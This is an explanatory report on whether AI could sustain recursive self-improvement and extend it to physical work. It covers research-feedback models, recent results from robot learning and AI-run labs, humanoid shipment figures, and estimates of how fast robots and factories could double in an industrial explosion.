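Tasks that resist automation are harder to assess because nobody knows which they will be. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test that gives some evidence, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Running more copies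 of the same system may therefore add less than the growth equation assumes. However, this was a single run, and a better model might not get stuck at the same point.

AI's uneven abilities could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI is good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips but bad at inventing new network designs. If that code already gets half of the chips' possible performance, perfecting it would double the speed and leave no further gains from that code. Progress would accelerate, then stall until AI or people improved the other parts.

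The main reply is theoretical. Davidson and colleagues, whose work Chan and colleagues summarise, show that if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough, the tasks not yet automated need not hold back progress. There are no good data on whether this will happen.

### Long training runs

In the growth equation, every gain feeds back into research immediately, but a real training run can take months. By the end of the 18 months that Chan and colleagues describe, software efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks, so most gains would have to reach the AI researchers without a full training run.

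Developers can shorten the self-improvement cycle by continuing to improve one model through post-training, or by training more efficiently so that they reach a given level of ability sooner. Ord doubts that such methods can shorten it indefinitely. The time one cycle takes, which he calls the generation time, depends on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips could take decades. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

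Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases if the generation time has a minimum. At first, people set the pace. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once they can't get any shorter, growth may continue at a very high but steady percentage rate. It finally levels off at some limit, perhaps that of silicon chips or of neural networks themselves. The growth equation might describe the accelerating phase well but be badly wrong about the steady phase that follows.

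*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar limit in a different way. If each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large, and a cycle takes six months, an advantage can grow by at most 50% every six months. Adding researchers and chips brings growth closer to that limit, but the limit rises only if the cycle gets shorter or each improvement leads to one more than 1.5 times as large.

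### The loops through chip design and chip production

Software is one of three loops. In the second, AI helps design better chips, or better ways of making them, and the chips run more AI. In the third, AI helps produce more chips, either by operating the machinery that makes them or by earning money to pay for them.

The last two need factories, which makes them much slower than the software loop. A new chip design is useless until a plant manufactures it, and a new manufacturing process may need equipment that doesn't exist yet. Producing more chips of the same design eventually requires more plants, plus data centres and power supplies to run the chips. This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, even though AI already helps engineers design chips.

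The third loop already operates through money. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of the companies' spending, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Building data centres depends on politics as well as engineering. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects.

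The slower loops matter because the strengths of the loops add up. If software alone scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 sustains acceleration, the two slower loops would need to add only 0.3 between them. But acceleration that depended on the slower loops would probably take years rather than months, because it could not get far ahead of construction.

### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Burtsev's central idea comes from how epidemics spread. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other, however few people are ill at the start. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research. It compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and it includes only gains that survive testing and reach the next system. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones, and below 1 their effects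 fade.

This is close to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, but Burtsev also separates the strength of the loop from the speed of progress. In his simplest model, extra money, staff or computing speeds everything up without changing the loop's strength. Progress can therefore be very fast without sustaining itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold looks at first like ordinary acceleration. The near-doubling at Anthropic is compatible with either a self-sustaining loop or ordinary acceleration. It would be more informative to know whether each new model helps more with building its successor than the previous model did.

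Ord is more doubtful about what measurement can show. Whether runaway growth eventually occurs depends on how ability and progress are related at every future stage, which a few months of data cannot establish. A loop that measures above 1 this year is some evidence of an explosion, but the number could fall next year as problems get harder. Burtsev's model also allows for this, since self-amplifying progress can end when a line of research is exhausted and start again after a breakthrough.

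Studying one company at a time could also miss the loop. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a gain of one unit into 0.7 units of further gain for itself and 0.4 for its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each unit of gain then produces 1.1 units across the two laboratories, but a study of either one alone would find only 0.7, which is below 1. These figures are invented, as are those in Burtsev's scenarios, and nobody has measured how much laboratories gain from each other.

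The speed-up could still do harm if it stayed below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the loop never sustains itself, but his stand-in for artificial superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. Ord gives a simpler example in which AI makes research ten times faster and never speeds it up again, which would mean a decade of progress every year.

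### Could AI research accelerate without the rest?

The condition for acceleration involves only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which the rest of the economy needs, accelerate too only if gains in software efficiency keep carrying over to them. That carry-over could shrink as the easy cases run out.

It could shrink because many kinds of work lack a quick and reliable way to score the result. Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at such work. The usual measures might not reveal this problem. Even if a METR time horizon rose to infinity, as it could in principle, that would show only that a model never fails at the kind of task in METR's collection.

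Nathan Lambert objects in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that current AI is getting more reliable at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few, and he does not expect that to transform whole fields. Greater reliability across many tasks fits much of what people see in everyday use. But Claude Mythos Preview sped up training code far more than a skilled person manages in a working day, which looks like a narrow superhuman ability in a field that contributes to AI self-improvement.

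Narrow progress could still spread. A system optimized only to raise a test score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either would help with almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI would improve much faster at mathematics and software than at work that depends on slow or messy feedback, including much manual work.

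## What can AI systems do in the physical world today?

The third claim in the argument, that the gains carry over to physical work, depends on whether machines can learn from feedback that is slower and messier than in software. A program that fails a test can run again a second later, but after a robot drops a cup, someone has to clean up the pieces. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that machines can partly learn under these conditions.

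### Learning from practice

A vision-language-action model first learns by imitating recordings of people controlling robots. A small error can put the robot in a position that none of the recordings cover, where it is likely to make a bigger error. Even a model that imitated perfectly would be no faster than the people it learned from.

Practice can help with both problems. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence taught a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the particular task. Next, the robot tried the task hundreds of times. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake.

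Judging a ten-minute attempt only as a whole gives little information about which movements helped. The team therefore trained another model, called a value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remained until success. If the robot makes more progress than predicted, the training program labels its latest movements as good. If the robot drops something, the predicted number of remaining steps jumps, and the program labels the latest movements as bad. The program always labels human corrections as good. The robot's model then trains on all the attempts, including failures, with the labels as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the "good" label, so the model produces the kind of movement that went with quick progress in training.

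Practice more than doubled a robot's successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Assembling boxes took the most practice. Output fell after the first round of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections, and doubled only after a second round of the same size. By then the robot could fold and label a box within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, though it still had trouble stacking the finished boxes.

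These are the company's own figures, and some of the time limits were generous, such as 200 seconds for a T-shirt and 500 for a button-up shirt. Even with a 90% success rate, a robot that attempted a double espresso every 200 seconds would fail almost twice an hour, so somebody would have to stay nearby.

People also had to judge the attempts and reset the equipment. An earlier Google DeepMind project, which finished in April 2024, automated much of this. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the number of steps left before success. They rewarded movements that lowered this number and counted an attempt as a success once it was close to zero. One person could then watch three or four robots at once, stepping in mainly when a block fell off a table or the blocks needed shuffling.

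After about 20 hours of practice, the robots' success rate at pushing one block to another rose from about 63% to 88%. In a simulated version of the task, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the robots' training recordings and tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from 63% to 85%, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

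This is self-improvement, with another copy of the model checking the results, but it isn't recursive. The check works only when the result is visible on camera. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket. The cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers had to supply that information. Many jobs that people do by feel have the same problem.

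### General-purpose models at the controls

Physical Intelligence's next model reduces the need for separate practice on each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained on demonstrations, videos of people, and earlier robots' attempts, including bad ones. Labels recorded how fast and how well each attempt had gone, so the model could learn from poor attempts without copying them. The paper reports that the model matches the specialised models at jobs such as making espresso, with no extra training on those jobs. The model also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert operators did on their first tries at controlling that robot. It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when someone talked it through the steps.

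GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, is a more direct test of whether gains in AI carry over to physical skill. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra beat the best published results on most of 12 robot benchmarks with no change to its weights. The π0.5 experiment, by contrast, had suggested that knowledge from the web adds little to physical skill. Before each test, Astra studied the recorded demonstrations and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs. During the test, it looked at the camera images, chose its next movements, saw what happened and tried again if they failed.

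One of the benchmarks, DexJoCo, tests robots with dexterous hands. In *Beyond Actions* (2026), π0.5 succeeded on 39% of the tasks and a newer specialised method on 51%. Astra reached 87%, though with up to ten times the usual number of steps. Even under the standard limit, Astra nearly doubled the best published score, so the extra steps don't explain the whole gap. On another benchmark, which requires precise two-armed work, the extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate, to 82%. Much of Astra's advantage seems to come from detecting mistakes and trying something else, and general-purpose models have been getting better at this in software too.

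A separate test also found large differences between general-purpose models. In *ManipScope* (2026), Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts at moving and placing objects, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, succeeded in 58. These totals are more informative than the results for single tasks, which had only five attempts each. Three successes out of five, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

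All of this makes the third claim more plausible than it looked a year earlier, but the 12 benchmarks were simulations. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including a humanoid. Astra did well at picking things up from a table and badly at handling soft objects, making precise contact and finishing long jobs. It could no longer make up for mistakes by taking ten times as many steps, because real machines have safety and mechanical limits and their surroundings keep changing while they work. Even simple tasks were far too slow and expensive for a business to accept.

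Pairing Astra with π0.5 worked better than Astra alone. π0.5, the smaller model, proposed movements, and Astra reviewed them before the robot carried them out. Frequent reviews were expensive, however. If reviews get cheaper, or smaller models need fewer of them, progress in general-purpose AI could reach robots quickly through such pairings.

### Project Fetch

Much robot work is ordinary programming, such as getting a computer to read a machine's sensors. In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much its models help with this work (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

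The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method, and made progress only after the organisers gave them a hint. However, the team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot. The Claude team also made an arithmetic mistake and sent their robot forward at a metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught it in time.

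At that point, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took nine minutes and 35 seconds. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general progress, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

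The comparison was with beginners, and a professional roboticist would have been much faster than either team. Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the push. People controlling the robot by hand managed this with some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. None of the tasks required Claude to control the robot's individual joints.

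Improvement was therefore very fast in the part of the job that resembles software and slow in the part that depends on physical contact. The fast improvement still matters for risk, because a model that can connect to an unfamiliar machine in minutes can use whatever the machine already does well, even if the model has no skill at designing movements.

### A laboratory run by GPT-5

A model can get physical results in a laboratory without human-like robotic dexterity, because existing machines can already move liquids. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the working parts of cells rather than inside living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how GPT-5 designed each batch of experiments and interpreted the results, while Ginkgo's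 automated laboratory did the physical work. Software checked that each design was complete before the machines ran it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports six rounds of experiments that tested more than 36,000 different mixtures. The cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best method, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. According to R&D World, the work took six months and needed little human intervention.

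The result shows that a language model can run a long series of physical experiments and produce something useful. It is weaker evidence that the model is a good biologist, because the project was much like the AI research tasks at which models already do well. It had a single number to improve, and the test protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield by shining light on it. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also warns against giving AI all the credit. An ordinary search program with 36,000 attempts might also have found a cheaper recipe, though perhaps not one as cheap.

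The project also suggests how fast AI can improve itself through physical experiments. It completed six rounds in six months, although each round tested thousands of mixtures at once. An AI agent working on code can go through hundreds of rounds in a day.

### How many robots there are, and what they do

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. But IFR defines an industrial robot as any automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm with at least three axes. It need not contain any AI, so these totals count robots whether or not a generative model controls them.

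Humanoid robots are far less common than industrial robots, and their numbers are less certain. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 22,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival firm's count of about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) puts Counterpoint's total for the first nine months at more than 38,000, which is less than 1% of the number of industrial robots in use. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots.

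Shipments are a poor measure of how much work the robots do. According to ITHome, most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that deal with the public in theme parks, shops and reception areas. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at a single chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree sells its robots mostly for research, teaching, software development and entertainment. Counterpoint says use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

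The rival firm's figures seem more optimistic, since "industrial and commercial" uses make up over 70% of shipments. The two accounts may not conflict, because greeting hotel guests is a commercial use. Some robots also seem to be doing more demanding work. ITHome reports that AgiBot's robots load machines and assemble parts at some factories, and that a pharmacy project by another company, Galbot, has moved from a trial to daily operation.

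### The dispute over dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks investors in humanoid robots are wasting their money. He called the idea of an all-purpose humanoid assistant "pure fantasy thinking" (Fortune, 2025). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however many billions companies spend on training them. He expects it to take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be used profitably.

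The strongest part of the argument for expecting slow progress is that training data lacks information about touch. When people button a shirt or turn a key, they constantly adjust to what their fingers feel. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed, so filming more people doing chores won't fill this gap. Developers would need hands with good sensors and many hours of recordings from them, which are expensive to collect and may be of little use for a hand of a different design.

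The best-known optimist, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. He said this six months before Brooks's essay, so he wasn't responding to its argument about touch. Nvidia also profits from spending on robots.

Amin and colleagues' robot learned to fold cloth, bend cardboard and lock a coffee holder into an espresso machine, using simple two-part grippers instead of hands. They list its inputs as images from three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers, with no touch sensors. Cameras and practice can evidently replace touch in more tasks than a sceptic might have expected.

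But they haven't replaced it everywhere. In *Beyond Actions*, the specialised method succeeded less than 10% of the time at assembly and at unlocking a tablet, even in simulation. Astra did much better on the same benchmark overall, but precise contact was one of its main weaknesses on real robots. It also often had trouble telling whether it had succeeded, which touch might help with.

Simulation is the usual remedy for the shortage of data, since simulated robots can practise day and night without breaking anything. But real friction, soft materials and worn parts are hard to simulate. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the gap by moving a model from reality to simulation. The model, which had learned from demonstrations on real robots, succeeded about 63% of the time on the real table and only about 22% in a simulation of it. A little practice in the simulation raised that to 59%, but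 a model moving from simulation to reality would need its practice on real machines.

Unlike robot arms at a bench, humanoids carry their own batteries, which limits how long and how hard they can work, and they can fall over. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, which would rule out most jobs that involve working next to other people.

Brooks's ten-year forecast looks too long for pairs of arms fixed to a table, which are already close to doing paid work, but it could still be right for humanoids. Sales figures don't settle this, because they show only that humanoids are profitable to sell, and Brooks was writing about robots that are profitable to use. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but many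 of its customers are laboratories and schools that don't expect a robot to earn back its price.

### Work that still needs people

People are still much better at jobs that involve soft or slippery materials, tight fits, unfamiliar mechanisms or a long chain of steps. Long jobs are difficult for robots even when each step is easy. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. Astra also lost track of side effects. In a simulated home, it sometimes left the refrigerator open when it moved on to the next step.

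Much of the remaining human work supports the robots. At Physical Intelligence, operators recorded demonstrations, judged attempts, stepped in when something went wrong and put everything back for the next try, while technicians maintained and repaired the machines. Better models can take over some of the judging and resetting, as the Google DeepMind project showed. Repairs are harder to automate because every fault is a little different and the work often involves small parts in awkward places. After the first Project Fetch, Anthropic drew a similar distinction between controlling an existing robot and designing, building and improving new ones.

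## Could robots build more robots, and how fast?

Robots already help to make other robots, but people still dig the ore, build the factories and repair the machines. The fourth claim in the argument, that physical capacity would grow fast, depends on machines taking over all of this work, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits industrial output. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) named this scenario in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

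In one way this loop is less demanding than the software loop, because robots can build more robots without new ideas. If technology stays the same and materials don't run out, the number of robots doubles at regular intervals. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed economists' models and found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even if people still did all the research. But growth accelerates only if robots and factories also get quicker or cheaper to build.

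Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical loop to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly at first, partly because making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's Moon factory

The idea of a machine that builds copies of itself is much older than today's robots. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first treating it seriously. He imagined a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape to find the right parts, join them into a copy of itself, copy the tape into the new machine and switch it on. This design leaves out making the parts, which is most of the work.

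In the summer of 1980, engineers in NASA's study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would use local materials to grow and eventually build copies of itself. They called the main difficulty closure, meaning that the system must supply every material, part and assembly technique it needs. If a factory can make everything except its own bearings, for example, the supply of bearings from outside limits how fast it can grow.

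Closure is easier on Earth because the system that copies itself can be a whole economy. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind many different machines, spread over many factories, that can together make all the machines in the group. They don't expect any single robot to build another.

### From directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them while planning the work of the whole factory. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. To get this figure, they multiply a doubling from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, a tripling from running ordinary firms like the best ones, and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs.

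The tenfold figure is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ better workers, so the calculation counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the number of manual workers won't double output unless there are enough machines and tools for them. But even a threefold gain would be very large, and it would require no progress in robotics.

In the next stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. Many early robots may be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for human bodies. More specialised machines would follow. Once machines can do every job involved in making more machines, the loop no longer depends on human labour.

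The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small organisms can reproduce quickly, with some bacteria doubling in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the flies and rats to argue that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. In January 2026, Davidson was still discussing the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* Fruit flies show that a fairly complicated machine can physically copy itself that fast, but not that anyone can design one that builds power stations, so this stage is much more speculative than automated factories.

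### Two estimates of the first doubling

According to Davidson and Hadshar's figures, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. At factory robots' 2025 growth rate, the next doubling would take about eight years. To see how much faster robots could multiply if they did all the work, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it, and estimate the doubling time in two ways.

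One way to estimate the speed is to compare the value factories add with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, an obvious error.) If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could duplicate itself in about two years. It could take longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. But automated factories could run all night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Weighing these factors, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

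The other way is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times as many hours, and if AI controlled it well enough to match the most productive people, it would get twice as much done per hour. It would then do $240,000 of work a year. Since it costs about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

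But a price of $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the robot factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Doubling the number of robots in one year means paying for the new factories within that year, which makes this part of the cost ten times higher. Building factories faster also costs more. A factory usually takes one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think these extra costs stop mattering much at a doubling time of around two years, which moves their estimate to between one and two years. They then bring it back to about one year by removing the cost of the human planning and design in today's robots.

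The paper's main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with an expected time of "a few years".

They are right to put less weight on the payback estimate. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which might not last once there were many robots. It also considers only money, which may not be what limits the growth in robot numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that a robot would pay for itself in less than six months, but points out that such profits would attract outside investors. The number of robots could then grow faster than their earnings alone would allow, up to the limit set by how fast they could be built.

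### Ten doublings, and what learning adds

Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by 1,024, which would turn today's 5 million factory robots into about 5 billion. This would take 60 years at one doubling every six years, or ten years at one doubling a year. If the doubling time instead starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, it would take about 5.4 years: three years for the first three doublings, 18 months for the next three, nine months for the three after that, and about six and a half weeks for the last.

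The halving comes from learning curves. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time production doubles, as manufacturers improve their designs and build on a larger scale. Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. They collected estimates of how many times production must double to halve the cost. The estimates ranged from one to 2.5 in hardware industries and from two to ten in energy, with about three for the whole economy. For robots, they expect between one and five. The only estimate they found for robots was one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't provide its raw data.

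Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling, as they did for solar energy. At that rate, ten doublings would bring the price of a $100,000 humanoid down to about $11,000. The result is very sensitive to the percentage. Todd gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries, and after ten doublings the price would be about $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%. A price of $600 is hard to believe for a machine full of motors, metal and batteries.

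Learning curves can't continue forever. In Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation, robots multiply until they use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, by which time their number is doubling in less than a second. Even the middle calculation gives a doubling time of a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar take this as support for doubling times of days or weeks, but a method that can give an answer of less than a second is weak support for that estimate. They also acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots do, which would limit how fast robots could multiply.

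### Counting the whole supply chain

Building a robot takes steel, and making steel takes ore, electricity and a steelworks. An estimate that counts only manufacturing leaves out much of this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumed that robots and computers did all the work and that production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017.

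He then calculated the fastest rate, *g*, at which this economy could grow if it reinvested everything. For each product, the following has to balance:

output = amount used up in making other things + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × stock of equipment needed

Suppose there were only one industry, and it needed a dollar of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that output would use up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of repairs. Fifty cents would be left over, so the industry could grow 50% a year. With 400 industries, a computer searches for the mix of output that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible.

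*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's article, shows how the answer changes as the assumptions become more realistic. These figures are for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel that cost twice as much | 1.0 years |
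| Delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

This supports Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, using better data and a method that counts the suppliers' suppliers. It also shows why a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast the economy can grow. Binder's robot costs $30,000 and pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy needs about a year to double because machinery, metalworks and buildings take longer to reproduce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later explains that the economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential industry can earn back the cost of its own equipment.

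Binder's article plays down the uncertainty about costs. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not affect growth significantly. But in the series' own figures, making robots and the computing they need ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5. Growth would still be fast, but considerably slower.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also looks at how production might change if labour became cheap. Factories could do without offices and payroll departments, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some older methods that needed more workers and less equipment. With these changes, Binder's central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

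According to the same analysis, the fastest rate at which American industry could have copied itself, if labour had been free, has more than halved since 1947. During those decades companies mostly learned to replace workers with machinery. That made goods cheaper, but it also raised the amount of equipment needed per unit of output, which determines the doubling time. Companies might well learn to save equipment once labour was nearly free, but learning curves based on past falls in cost are weak evidence of how quickly they would do so.

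Binder's method can also miss a bottleneck in a single part, which is NASA's closure problem again. In the discussion below the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that factories for the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year, regardless of spending. Binder doubted this but said he hadn't investigated it in detail, and that the tables could hide the problem inside a larger industry.

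### The first few years

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes far too few machines. Machinery accounts for about 1% of American output and would account for about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction's share would rise from about 5% to 20%.

In a second set of calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder let an imaginary planner change the mix as quickly as possible while people kept consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metals doubled within months. Energy grew more slowly because power stations need a lot of equipment and the energy industry is already large. With factories running at their current hours, energy output took about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots reached tens of millions within the first few years.

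The estimate of four years to the first doubling is more useful for judging risk than the one-year estimate, because it describes what would happen after a breakthrough in today's world. It is optimistic in some respects, since it assumes that AI can already do every job and that the planner never invests in the wrong thing. But companies might have built much of the necessary machinery by the time such AI existed, which would shorten the time to the first doubling.

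### Minerals and energy

Fundamental physical limits are too far away to matter in the early years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that people use around 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, and concludes that such limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

Minerals constrain growth more, but only slightly. As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment to extract each ton. Binder estimates that they would need two to three times as much for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings. This barely changes the growth rate because mining is such a small part of the economy.

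Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the recoverable oil. Coal would last, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to nuclear power or to solar with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5, assuming the costs Binder projects for 2030. His solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

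### Building time and permits

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, collects construction times for factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Building a factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, though six to nine is possible when budget is not a constraint. Most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

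These delays matter more as growth gets faster. If a year's output would pay for *a* times the existing equipment, and new equipment takes *L* years to start working, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With *a* = 1 and a delay of half a year, growth is about 70% a year. Doubling *a* raises it only to about 113%. Better machines therefore add less and less growth unless builders also work faster. Some steps take a minimum time however well they are planned, because concrete has to set and a chip plant needs many production runs before most of its chips work.

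Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that permits take no time. That is a very large assumption, given that local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. Binder replies that if one state refused to allow robot factories, a neighbouring state would accept them, and that a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. This is convincing for factories, which companies can put almost anywhere, but less so for mines, which have to go where the ore is, and for power lines, which have to cross other people's land. Regulation seems more likely to delay an industrial explosion by years than to prevent one permanently.

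### Demand and the jobs left over

Growth also depends on demand for what the factories produce. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings of the whole economy. Further growth would need another purpose, such as an arms race in which each government keeps building because its rivals do. Lack of demand therefore probably wouldn't stop the early growth, but it is a good reason to doubt projections of ten doublings in total output. The number of robots could double ten times with much less growth in output, because people still do most physical work and robots would at first mainly replace them.

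Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, because people who lost other jobs could do the remaining tasks. This works only if those people can learn the tasks quickly and live near the work. A former accountant, for example, would need training before repairing robots.

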